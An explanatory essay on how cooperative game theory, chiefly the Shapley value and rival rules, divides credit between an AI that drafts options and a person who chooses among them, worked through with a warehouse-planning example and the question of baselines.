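# Dividing credit between an AI that proposes and a person who chooses: the Shapley value and its rivals

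## What is divided when an AI proposes and a person chooses?

In many uses of artificial intelligence (AI), a system drafts several options and a person picks one or rejects them all. Dividing credit between the two means working out how much of the result is due to each. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics about how parties share what they produce together, has several rules for this. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Its rivals can divide the credit differently even when there are only two parties, both for good outcomes and for prevented disasters.

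Suppose a manager wants to reorganise a warehouse, and an AI drafts ten plans and ranks them. The manager reads all ten and chooses the one ranked fourth. The staff carry it out, and the other nine go unused. The manager could also have rejected all ten. Here the AI is the *proposer* and the manager is the *selector*.

Many people already work this way. In June 2025 OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, generate several responses to a single task so that the user can pick the best, a feature its *Codex changelog* (2026) lists as "Best of N". *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) describes a similar process in generative design software, where designers supply a prompt or a sketch, then compare, select and refine the candidates the system returns. People also turn proposals down. In one case in *Offloading Score* (2026), a participant building a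 break timer with an AI assistant read its proposed overhaul of the interface, did not apply it, and went on testing and editing by hand.

### The open agency model

In early 2023 the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler turned this everyday division of labour into a proposal for AI safety in *The Open Agency Model*. He suggested splitting up the jobs that much of the earlier writing on AI safety had given to a single powerful agent, which has goals, makes its own plans (perhaps secretly) and carries them out. In his model, generative models take a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are never used. Separate critics help to compare the plans. Other systems then carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch the results and the plan is revised along the way. This works only if the plans are legible, and Drexler considers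 a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

That first essay leaves it partly open who chooses. A follow-up from March 2023, *Role Architectures*, says more firmly that "choice is a human function", with AI systems evaluating and explaining. In Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing models generate plans and humans still choose among them, helped by AI advisers that point out problems and trade-offs. But these are roles, and Drexler notes that a highly capable AI could in principle fill any of them. One reader of the first essay worried that human decision-makers would be too slow to compete, and another replied that a model of human preferences could do the evaluating.

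So the case for safety depends partly on the selector using their own judgment. A manager who always took the top-ranked of the ten plans would get the same warehouse as an AI acting on its own first idea.

### Why anyone wants a number

One reason to measure the person's part is to check for that kind of empty approval. If the outcome would have been just as good without the manager, the manager may not control anything.

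Accountability is another. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) takes it to mean that actors justify their decisions and face consequences for them, which requires some way of dividing the blame when several actors produce one outcome. The paper scores each agent for its part in the gap between the team's result and the best result the team could have achieved.

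It is hard to divide credit or blame just by looking at what happened. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a sepsis patient over a series of steps. In one run where the treatment failed, they estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. But the override would also have changed what the clinician and the AI did at later steps. The 82% measures how much that one decision mattered, but a hospital would still not know how to divide responsibility for the failure between the clinician and the AI.

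Similar questions come up over pay and professional credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel's *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) considers a software engineer who builds a feature on an open-source library and a lawyer who drafts a contract from a colleague's precedent. It asks whose contributions should earn credit for the finished work.

Engineers who train teams of AI agents want a separate reward for each agent, because a single reward for the whole team does not show which agent helped. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) computes these rewards from an approximation to the Shapley value, in which a worker agent's credit is the reward for a run minus the reward for the same run without that agent.

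### Players, coalitions and four numbers

A *cooperative game* consists of a set of players and a *value function*, v, which assigns a number to every group of players. Any such group is a *coalition*, including the group of everybody and the group of nobody. The *coalition value* v(S) is the worth of the outcome when only the players in S take part. By convention, v(nobody) is 0, so every other value measures how much better the outcome is than when no one takes part.

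In economics, the players in a cooperative game are typically people or firms that can make binding agreements. Dividing credit requires only that the outcome depend on who takes part, so the AI does not need to want anything or make an agreement with anyone.

Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Three players form eight, and ten form 1,024. A proposer and a selector form four, so their game is described by four numbers, one for each coalition. In the warehouse example, one point stands for a thousand dollars saved in a year.

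| Who takes part | What happens | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The warehouse stays as it is | v(nobody) = 0 |
| The person | The manager devises a plan without the AI, and the staff carry it out | v(person) = 40 |
| The AI | The staff carry out the AI's top-ranked plan, and nobody checks it | v(AI) = 60 |
| Both | The manager picks one of the AI's ten plans, and the staff carry it out | v(both) = 90 |

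The 40 and the 60 are *solo values* and the 90 is the *joint value*. The AI is the better planner, but the manager has information about the building that the AI lacks, such as which loading door jams in winter. The manager can therefore tell that the fourth-ranked plan will save 90 and the top-ranked plan only 60.

Of these four situations, only the last one happened. In the others, at least one party is absent, and whoever sets up the game has to assume what happens in its place. This assumption is called the *baseline*. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of AI agents, defines v(S) as the outcome when the agents in S follow their learned policies and all the others follow a fixed baseline policy. In the warehouse, the baseline for an absent manager is that the staff accept the top-ranked plan. Other baselines are possible and would change the 60.

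Solo figures from real work do exist. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 3, AI systems drafted courses of action for battle managers. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best system scored 97% for viability and tactical validity and took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their options passed. These figures look like v(AI) and v(person), but only for drafting options. To divide credit for a mission, we would also need to know how missions turn out when battle managers choose among the AI's drafts and when nobody chooses.

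The warehouse is also a favorable example, because the pair does better than either party alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on human-AI collaboration, found that people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation on average, across 1,955 measured effects. For 171 of those effects, the experimenters had also tested the AI on its own, and there the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so a joint value of 90 is quite possible but can't be assumed. If the manager's choices had brought the outcome down to 55, the warehouse would have done 5 points worse than if the AI had been left unchecked.

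### Thirty and fifty do not make ninety

The AI alone reaches 60, and together they reach 90, so the manager adds 30. This is the manager's *marginal contribution*, the change in coalition value when a party joins those already present. The manager alone reaches 40, so the AI's marginal contribution when it joins the manager is 90 − 40 = 50. Each figure is a sensible measure of the difference one party made, but they add up to 80, which is 10 less than the outcome is worth.

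Crediting each party with its solo value does not work either, since 40 and 60 make 100.

The gap is 10 in both cases. Suppose, for example, 10 points of the savings come from clearing a blocked aisle, which either party would have thought of alone. The manager's solo 40 and the AI's solo 60 both include those 10 points, so adding the solo values counts them twice. If each party is credited only with what it adds to the other's solo value, neither gets credit for those points, because the other would have had the aisle cleared anyway.

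In general, with v(nobody) = 0, the two marginal contributions add up to

(v(both) − v(AI)) + (v(both) − v(person)) = v(both) + [v(both) − v(AI) − v(person)].

The bracket is the joint value minus the two solo values, here 90 − 100 = −10. The contributions add up to the joint value only when the bracket is zero. If neither party could achieve anything without the other, each would have a marginal contribution of 90, and the total would be 180 for an outcome worth 90. If each party could have reached the full 90 alone, both marginal contributions would be zero, and neither would get credit for the 90 points of savings.

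The same problem arises in dividing blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues examine a method that scores each agent by how much better the team would have done if that agent alone had changed its behaviour in the best possible way. The scores can add up to more than the whole shortfall, as the solo values do in the warehouse. When only a coordinated change would have helped, the method assigns very little blame, because no agent could have improved the result by changing alone.

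Adding the parties one at a time does account for exactly 90. If the manager comes first, the manager contributes 40 and the AI then adds 50. If the AI comes first, it contributes 60 and the manager adds 30. The manager's share is therefore 40 or 30 depending on the order, and the four numbers don't determine which order is right. The Shapley value averages each party's share over the two orders. Some of its rivals use only one order, and others don't require the shares to add up to the total.

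### Contribution, blame and payment

The 30 points measure the manager's causal effect, since the outcome is worth 90 with the manager and would have been worth 60 without. Praise and blame depend on what people knew, what they intended and what their job required of them, and v includes none of these. If the manager had meant to approve the top-ranked plan and clicked on the fourth by accident, the manager would still have made a difference of 30, but nobody would praise the manager's judgment.

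*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) similarly argues that a record of who contributed what can serve as evidence, but cannot settle whether a contribution was legitimate, whether it should reduce someone's professional credit, or who answers for harm. The argument is conceptual and rests on two illustrative cases. In one, a peer reviewer submits an AI's objections to a paper without being able to defend them, and remains formally responsible for a judgment that the AI largely made. In the other, a journalist checks and vouches for every line of an article, but loses standing with colleagues once they learn that AI helped with the draft. Ye also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the nearest human even though that person had little control. A person can easily have a small causal share in an outcome and still receive a large share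 of the blame, and whether they should depends on what their duties were.

Payment is a separate question, because prices depend on the alternatives and on bargaining. The AI adds 50 points to what the manager could do alone, but the warehouse will not pay its supplier fifty thousand dollars a year if a competitor sells equally good drafts for two thousand. Prices also affect what people do next, which is a reason to judge a payment rule by the behaviour it encourages. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that good incentives can conflict badly with fairness. When a creator can produce a work in more than one way, there are cases in which every rule that meets three fairness conditions, as the Shapley value does, gives the creator the most credit for the version with the least total value.

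Rewards for training AI agents are meant more to shape future behavior than to record past contributions, and designers adjust them for that purpose. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the agent that plans the work receives a reward in proportion to the average credit of the worker agents it directs, with every negative credit counted as zero. The planner's reward is therefore the same whether a worker makes the result worse or merely fails to help. This may be useful in training, but someone investigating why a job went wrong would want to see the negative credits.

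## How does the Shapley value split an outcome between two parties?

The Shapley value gives the two joining orders equal weight. The manager's 40 and 30 average to a share of 35, the AI's 60 and 50 average to 55, and the two shares add up to 90. For any proposer and selector:

person's share = ½[v(person) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(both) − v(AI)]

AI's share = ½[v(AI) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(both) − v(person)]

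The two orders are only a way of calculating. In the warehouse, the AI drafted its plans before the manager chose one, but the formula doesn't use that fact. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two parties, the manager is equally likely to arrive first or after the AI.

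Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, starts from the idea that players should be able to evaluate any prospect, including having to play a game. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, compares the Shapley value to the utility of a gamble, since both are estimates made in advance. Dividing credit was not Shapley's original purpose, so using the value to divide credit for a finished reorganisation needs a separate justification. People usually justify it by showing that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions.

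### Shapley's four conditions

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the joint value, here 90.
- *Symmetry*: parties that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares. When there are only two parties, equal solo values are enough for this.
- *Null player*: a party that never changes the value of any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if a game is the sum of two smaller games with the same players, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the smaller games.

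In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list has three conditions because one of them covers both efficiency and null players.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four conditions. Suppose the 90 points consist of 50 saved on labour and 40 saved on fuel. The manager alone would have saved 30 on labour and 10 on fuel, and the AI alone 20 and 40. The formula then gives the manager 30 of the labour savings and 5 of the fuel savings, which again makes 35. Without additivity, the manager's credit could depend on whether the accountants count the two savings together or separately. Hart mentions another reading of the condition, in which the parties play one of two equally likely games and each party's value is the average of its values in the two.

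We can see why the four conditions allow only one split by writing the warehouse example as the sum of three simpler games. In the first, 40 points are gained whenever the manager takes part. In the second, 60 points are gained whenever the AI takes part. In the third, 10 points are lost, but only when both take part. These games add up to the original values of 40 for the manager alone, 60 for the AI alone and 90 for both together.

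The AI is a null player in the game worth 40, so the manager gets all 40. The manager is a null player in the game worth 60, so the AI gets all 60. In the game worth −10 the two parties are interchangeable, so each gets −5. By additivity, the manager's total share is 40 − 5 = 35 and the AI's is 60 − 5 = 55. These are the same shares we get by using joining orders.

Game theorists call the three amounts *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes the Shapley value, for any number of players, as sharing each coalition's dividend equally among its members. The −10 in the warehouse is the overlap between the two solo values.

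Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, argues that one of the four conditions, the null-player condition, is too strong in some settings, because a member of society who cannot contribute may still be entitled to part of what the society produces. Feys's weaker version guarantees such a player a fixed fraction of an equal share. That seems reasonable for dividing income, but it is a poor way to measure what a selector did. A person who has no ideas of their own and approves whatever the AI ranks first changes nothing, yet would get 15 of the 60 points a plan saves if the guaranteed fraction were one half.

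### Young's condition

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity, which may seem too technical to count as fairness. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), Young replaced both additivity and the null-player condition with one requirement. As Hart states it, a party's share may depend only on that party's own marginal contributions. If the manager's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the manager's share must be the same in both, whatever else differs. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

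The proof is short for two parties. The manager's marginal contributions are 40 when working alone and 30 when joining the AI. They would be the same in a hypothetical warehouse where each party has a solo value of 40 and the joint value is 70, since 70 − 40 = 30. The parties there are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 35. By Young's condition, the manager must also get 35 in the real warehouse. The same argument for the AI uses a hypothetical warehouse with two solo values of 60 and a joint value of 110, so the AI gets 55.

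An earlier version, Young's working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), states the requirement in a stronger form, that a party's share must not fall if its marginal contributions all rise or stay the same. The weaker form is enough for the proof. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate the theorem for blame, where the parties divide a shortfall instead of a gain.

This is probably the better foundation for credit between an AI and a person, because it comes close to what people mean by crediting someone for the difference they made. But it depends heavily on symmetry. Hart notes that rules without symmetry, such as weighted versions of the Shapley value, can also satisfy Young's condition. With two parties, a weighted version counts one joining order more than the other, so the manager's share could be anything from 30 to 40. The argument supports a share of exactly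 35 only if the difference between proposing and selecting gives no reason to favour either order.

### The joint value does not affect the gap

Both shares contain half of v(both). When we subtract one share from the other, the joint value therefore cancels out:

AI's share − person's share = v(AI) − v(person)

In the warehouse example, the two shares (55 and 35) differ by 20, as do the solo values (60 and 40). In the table, the solo values stay the same and only how well the manager chooses changes.

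| What the manager does with the ten plans | Joint value | Manager's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a plan slightly worse than the top-ranked one | 55 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| Takes the top-ranked plan | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Picks the fourth-ranked plan, as in the example | 90 | 35 | 55 |
| Finds a plan on the list that saves twice as much as the top-ranked one | 120 | 50 | 70 |

The manager is 20 points behind the AI in every row. Even a manager whose choice doubles the savings gets less credit than the AI, and can catch up only by becoming better at planning without it. This is odd for a measure of selecting, because the Shapley value ranks the two parties by what each would have done alone, although neither acted alone.

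The row with a joint value of 60 shows a different problem, which is that empty approval does not always lead to a low Shapley share. The manager approves the AI's first idea and the staff get the same result they would have got without a manager, yet the manager still receives 20 points. These points come from the order in which the manager joins first and contributes 40 with a plan that nobody used. The null-player condition does not rule this out, because a manager who could have produced a plan alone is not a null player. The manager's share reaches zero only if their choices reduce the joint value to 20, which is 40 points worse than leaving the AI unchecked.

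### Each party gets half of every extra point

Because v(both) has a weight of ½ in both formulas, raising the joint value by 10 raises each share by 5, whichever party caused the improvement, provided the solo values stay the same. In the second and third rows of the table, the AI's list is the same and only the manager's choice changes. The savings rise by 30 points, and the AI is credited with 15 of them.

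There is a reasonable case for this, because the fourth-ranked plan came from the AI and the manager working alone would not have had it to choose. The AI's list is worth more when the manager chooses well. The manager also shares the credit when the AI drafts better plans. If the AI added an eleventh plan that saved 100 and the manager picked it, the manager would get 5 of the 10 extra points, even though the AI did all the drafting.

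Still, the manager's choice raised savings from 60 to 90. This attribution compares two ways the manager could behave while the AI behaves the same in both. The Shapley value compares presence with absence for both parties, and it isn't designed to trace an improvement to its source. An employer deciding whether to train managers to read AI plans should look at the full 30-point gain, not the half that the Shapley value assigns to the manager.

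### The difference-made rule

The *difference-made rule* credits each party with the joint value minus what the others would have achieved without it. Hart describes paying people by their marginal contributions as an old principle, particularly in economics. In the warehouse, the rule gives the AI 50 and the manager 30, leaving 10 points unassigned.

With two parties, the Shapley value gives each party its credit under the difference-made rule plus half of this remainder. The manager gets 30 + 5 and the AI gets 50 + 5. If the difference-made credits add up to more than the joint value, each party gives up half of the excess. Both credits change by the same amount in either case, so the two rules always give the same party more credit, and by the same margin, which is 20 here.

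Hart also reports a neat way of repairing the difference-made rule, which he and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. They give each coalition a second number, its *potential*, and calculate the differences from the potentials instead of the coalition values. The potentials must be such that the differences always add up to the coalition's real value. In the warehouse the manager alone has a potential of 40 and the AI alone has 60. The potential P of the pair has to satisfy

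(P − 60) + (P − 40) = 90

so P is 95. The manager's difference is then 95 − 60 = 35 and the AI's is 95 − 40 = 55. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this works for any number of players and always produces the Shapley value.

### Rules that agree for two parties

Several other well-known rules give the same split here. The *Banzhaf index* averages a party's marginal contributions over all the coalitions it could join, while the Shapley value averages them over the orders in which the parties can join. The manager can join only two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing the AI, and each corresponds to one order, so both averages are 35. Feys calls the agreement for two players "unsurprising".

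*Equal division of the surplus* gives each party its solo value, then splits the remainder equally. Here the remainder is 90 − 100 = −10, so the manager gets 40 − 5 = 35 and the AI gets 60 − 5 = 55. With three or more parties, both this rule and the Banzhaf value can differ from the Shapley value, and the Banzhaf shares may no longer add up to the total.

Some rules give a different split from the Shapley value even for two parties. One divides the surplus in proportion to the solo values instead of equally. The *solidarity value*, which Feys attributes to Nowak and Radzik, credits a party that joins a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members instead of the party's own. Equal division gives each party half the total, whatever their solo values.

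| Rule | Manager | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Banzhaf index | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Equal division of the surplus | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Proportional division of the surplus | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Solidarity value | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Equal division | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Difference-made rule | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The solidarity value and equal division both help the weaker party and can give credit to a null player, one who contributes nothing. Someone who wants to measure contribution has little reason to use them. That leaves a narrow range of answers for the manager, from 30 to 36.

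The numbers that go into the formula matter more than the choice between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which give the same split here. The manager's Shapley share rises by half a point for each point added to v(person) or v(both), and falls by half a point for each point added to v(AI). In the warehouse example, only the 90 comes from something that happened. The 60 is an estimate of what the AI's top-ranked plan would have saved. If estimates ran from 50 to 80, the manager's share would run from 40 down to 25, even though the manager did the same thing in every case.

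### When both are needed and when either would do

The Shapley value also gives the same answer, an equal split, in three very different situations. In one warehouse, the manager has no plan of their own and the AI's top-ranked plan would fail completely because it depends on the door that jams, so only the two together achieve anything. In a second, the best layout is so obvious that the manager would have drawn it alone and the AI ranks it first. In a third, the manager and the AI improve different halves of the building by the same amount, and neither affects the other's half.

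| | v(person) | v(AI) | v(both) | Shapley share of each | Difference-made credit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Separate halves | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Either would do | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 0 |

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which uses Shapley values to price the separate skills of an AI agent, explains both extremes as fair treatment. Players that duplicate each other split the value they duplicate, and players that complement each other are rewarded for what they make possible together. Both explanations are sensible, but you can't tell from a share of 45 which case applies. Removing the manager eliminates all the savings in the warehouse where both are needed, but changes nothing in the warehouse with the obvious layout.

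The difference-made rule distinguishes the three cases, although its credits add up to the savings only in the case of the separate halves. The 90 and the 0 are useful for working out whether the manager matters, but not for recording where the savings came from.

### Sempere's case for a rule that adds up

The best-known informal argument for preferring the Shapley value is about charity. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) makes it to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them measure a donor's impact by comparing the world with the donor to the world without. They call this counterfactual impact, and it is the same as the difference-made rule.

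In Sempere's main example, which he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob fund the large project together, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units, because the project needs both their contributions. If they fund the two small projects, each gets credit for only 10. Donors who maximize their counterfactual credit will choose the large project, and the world gets 15 units of good instead of 20. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so donors who maximize their Shapley shares will choose the small projects.

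Dividing the counterfactual credit by the number of donors would also fix this example, but not Sempere's example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, which is still zero when divided by two. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

The double counting can be subtler when the parties are unequal. Sempere imagines that a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets and thereby attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million and the foundation's $400,000, which together is $200,000 more than they spent. Their Shapley shares are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the $1.4 million they spent.

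Sempere also objects to letting credit depend on timing. If Alice waits until Bob has paid and then completes the large project, she may feel entitled to all 15 units, but the Shapley value does not give her all the credit for acting last. Sempere mistakenly attributes this property to linearity, which concerns adding games together, as with the two ledgers. The Shapley value does not depend on timing because it averages over the possible orders.

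The argument is convincing for accounts. If every charity reports the full value of every project that could not have happened without it, the reports will add up to more good than the charities did together. If a firm credits its managers and its AI systems in the same way, the credited savings will exceed the savings in its books. But this does not by itself favour the Shapley value, since the shares under equal division also add up to the total, and they match the Shapley value for Alice and Bob and for Newton and Leibniz. The case for the Shapley value still depends on Shapley's conditions or Young's.

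The Shapley value is weaker as advice about what to do next. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the large project and cannot get it back. Alice can now add 15 units of good by completing that project or 10 by funding a small one. If she compares her Shapley shares, which are 7.5 and 10, she will choose the small project and do less good. A defender can reply that Bob's money is now part of the background, which leaves Alice as the only player, and Sempere notes that with a single player the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. That reply seems right, but it implies that a person facing a fixed situation should go by the difference they would make. A manager who already has the AI's ten plans and is deciding whether to spend an afternoon reading them should weigh the afternoon against the 30 points that reading them would add, not against the manager's Shapley share of 35.

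## What would each party have achieved without the other?

The manager's 30 and 35 both depend on the assumption that, without a manager, the staff would have carried out the AI's top-ranked plan and saved 60. The two Shapley shares differ by the same amount as the two solo values, so changing this assumption can change which party gets more credit, even if the manager picks the same plan from the same list.

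Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that under any rule meeting their fairness conditions, credit cannot depend on unused alternatives once the coalition values are fixed. But they note that this "does not rule out using counterfactuals to define the game itself". In the warehouse example, the nine unused plans and the plan the manager never drew up can affect the credit only through the solo values.

### What happens when nobody chooses

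Suppose that only what happens to the AI's plans without a manager changes. The manager alone would still save 40, and the two together would still save 90.

| Without the manager | v(AI) | AI's share | Manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff carry out the top-ranked plan | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| The staff carry out a plan drawn at random from the ten | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| The plans sit in an inbox | 0 | 25 | 65 |

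Each row describes a kind of deployment. The 60 row describes software that acts on its first choice unless someone steps in, such as a stock system that places its recommended order at midnight. The 30 row describes a generator that returns candidates in no meaningful order, so someone without the manager's knowledge could only pick at random. The 0 row describes a coding assistant whose changes take effect only when a programmer accepts them. The permission rule, under which the AI's proposals have no effect unless the person approves them, gives the same 25 and 65.

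A simple way to find the right row is to check what happens when the manager is on holiday. The answer depends on how the software is deployed. If an engineer switches it from acting by default to waiting for approval, the manager's share rises from 35 to 65, even though the manager has not become any better at choosing. The higher share is reasonable as a measure of how much depends on the manager turning up, because the AI's plans now achieve nothing without the manager.

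The 30 in the random row is an average, which can mislead. Researchers have studied this problem in explaining machine-learning predictions, where the players are a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, and an absent input needs a stand-in value. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that credit measured against a randomly drawn stand-in is the average of the credits measured against each possible stand-in. In the warehouse, the manager's share is 65 minus half of what the drawn plan would save. It is 20 if the draw is the fourth-ranked plan and 65 if the drawn plan saves nothing. The average over all ten plans is 50.

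Merrick and Taly found a case where the average hid a large effect. In a model that predicted 210 bike rentals for a certain hour, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative effects cancelled out. Yet it had the largest effect of any input in more than 60% of the single comparisons. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may also be no real case with the average outcome. For example, perhaps none of the ten plans would save exactly 30.

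### What the manager would have done without the AI

The manager's 40 is also open to question, because it is right only if the manager would have devised a plan unaided. If the firm had not bought this AI, the manager might have used an older tool and picked a plan from its list that saved 70, or might have had no time to plan and done nothing. The table gives the manager's share of the 90 points for each combination, and the AI gets the rest.

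| Without the AI, the manager | AI alone: top-ranked plan (60) | AI alone: random plan (30) | AI alone: nothing happens (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks from the older tool's list (70) | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| plans unaided (40) | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| does nothing (0) | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The manager's share ranges from 15 to 80 points. With the original solo values, the reasonable rules varied only between 30 and 36, so the baseline matters far more here than the choice of rule. The baseline is also very open to argument. The AI's supplier could say the manager would have done nothing alone and claim 75 points, while the manager could cite the older tool and the approval button and claim 80.

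Which row to use depends on the decision. A firm deciding whether to renew its subscription should compare the AI with the older tool, and by that comparison the AI is worth 20 extra points to the manager. If the firm is deciding whether its managers should use AI at all, it should compare the AI with unaided planning, which puts the AI's worth at 50 points.

A solo value of zero can also be accurate for a capable person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and they rely on different evidence. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. If the hospital treats patients only when the disease is more likely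 than not, it would never treat anyone based on the doctor's or the AI's judgment alone.

### Replacing a party instead of removing it

Replacing the AI with the older tool is different from removing it. Engineers who train groups of AI agents have used both comparisons. *Who Deserves the Reward?* removes a worker agent from the run. An older paper, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describes two kinds of reward. The "Aristocrat" utility compares what an agent did with its average action, and the "Wonderful Life" utility compares it with one fixed action, which is easier to calculate. The fixed action can amount to removal, as in the experiments in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, where each agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar and the fixed action is to pick no night.

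Suppose a typical manager would choose a plan from the AI's list that saves 80. Our manager then adds 10 points compared with a typical manager and 30 compared with no manager. The first comparison helps in deciding on a bonus, and the second in deciding whether the job should exist. If every manager would have picked the fourth-ranked plan, replacing one with another would change nothing, but a warehouse with no manager would still lose 30 points. We should therefore use the comparison with no manager to find out whether human judgment affects the outcome at all.

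Replacement can also change the total to be divided. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version called Baseline Shapley in which every absent player takes a baseline value, even when all the players are absent. Suppose that the older tool's own top-ranked plan would save 50, and that the staff would carry it out if both the AI and the manager were absent. The four values are now 50 for nobody, 70 for the manager, 60 for the AI and 90 for both:

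manager's share = ½(70 − 50) + ½(90 − 60) = 25

AI's share = ½(60 − 50) + ½(90 − 70) = 15

The shares add up to 40 because the warehouse would have saved the other 50 anyway. The earlier table totals 90 even in its top row, because it assumes nobody would run the older tool without the manager.

### The theorems do not choose the baseline

Shapley's and Young's theorems determine a single split once we have the four numbers, but not where those numbers should come from. Sundararajan and Najmi compared the ways researchers set up the game for explaining predictions and concluded that these "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

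Different methods can give different credit even when all of them compute exact Shapley values, as Merrick and Taly show with a toy hiring model for a moving company. The model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether the applicant can lift. In the data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the popular SHAP method gives his sex and his lifting 0.05 each. Two other methods give his lifting nothing, but one gives his sex 0.10 and the other 0.50. SHAP credits lifting because it fills in an absent input using people who share the known ones. If the known input is that an applicant lifts well, those people are all men, so the model recommends them and lifting seems to matter.

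A firm could easily make the same mistake with its AI if it estimated v(AI) from past jobs in which a manager let the top-ranked plan go ahead, because managers approve plans that look good. If top-ranked plans would save 60 on average and the approved ones saved 80, the firm would put v(AI) at 80. The manager's share would fall from 35 to 25, and the AI would get credit for the manager's skill in spotting its better plans. The firm could get a more reliable estimate by choosing some low-stakes jobs at random and carrying out the top-ranked plan unchecked.

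The manager's solo value is hard to measure because a manager who has read the ten plans can no longer plan as if they hadn't. The firm needs a plan that the manager wrote before reading them, or one from a similar manager who never saw them.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that there is rarely a neutral baseline for the tables of data it considers, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the result substantially. Merrick and Taly recommend starting from a specific question. They looked at a loan application that a model had rejected. The applicant's income and credit score had almost no effect on the predicted risk of default when compared with all applications, but each raised it by 0.02 when compared with accepted applications. An applicant who wants to know why others got a loan needs the second comparison. For the warehouse, "Why did we save 90 instead of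 the 60 the software would have saved on its own?" is a good question because it includes the baseline.

### Replaying a run with different choices

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a method that makes the baseline an explicit setting. The method is designed for reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. The players are the individual actions in one recorded run. The method replaces some of these actions with others drawn from a *baseline policy* (a rule for choosing actions), simulates what would have followed, and subtracts the new reward from the real one. It repeats this for different sets of actions and combines the differences using Shapley's weights. The credits add up to the real reward minus the reward from a run with every action replaced.

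Li and colleagues list three possible baseline policies. We can apply each of them to the manager's choice while leaving the AI's list as it is:

- *A random policy.* The manager picks blindly from the ten plans, which saves 30 on average. The real choice was worth 60 more.
- *A reference policy.* The manager follows a fixed rule, such as taking the top-ranked plan, which saves 60. The real choice was worth 30 more.
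- *The same policy sampled again.* The same manager chooses again from the same list. If they would pick the fourth-ranked plan half the time and the top-ranked plan otherwise, they would save 75 on average. The real choice was worth 15 more.

Li and colleagues use the last option for training because it shows whether an action turned out better than what the agent usually does. It is a poor choice for dividing credit. On a day when the manager picked the top-ranked plan, the credit would be 60 − 75 = −15. Because the baseline is the manager's own usual result, the credits average out to zero over many days for any manager, good or bad. Even one who always picked the best plan would get zero every time.

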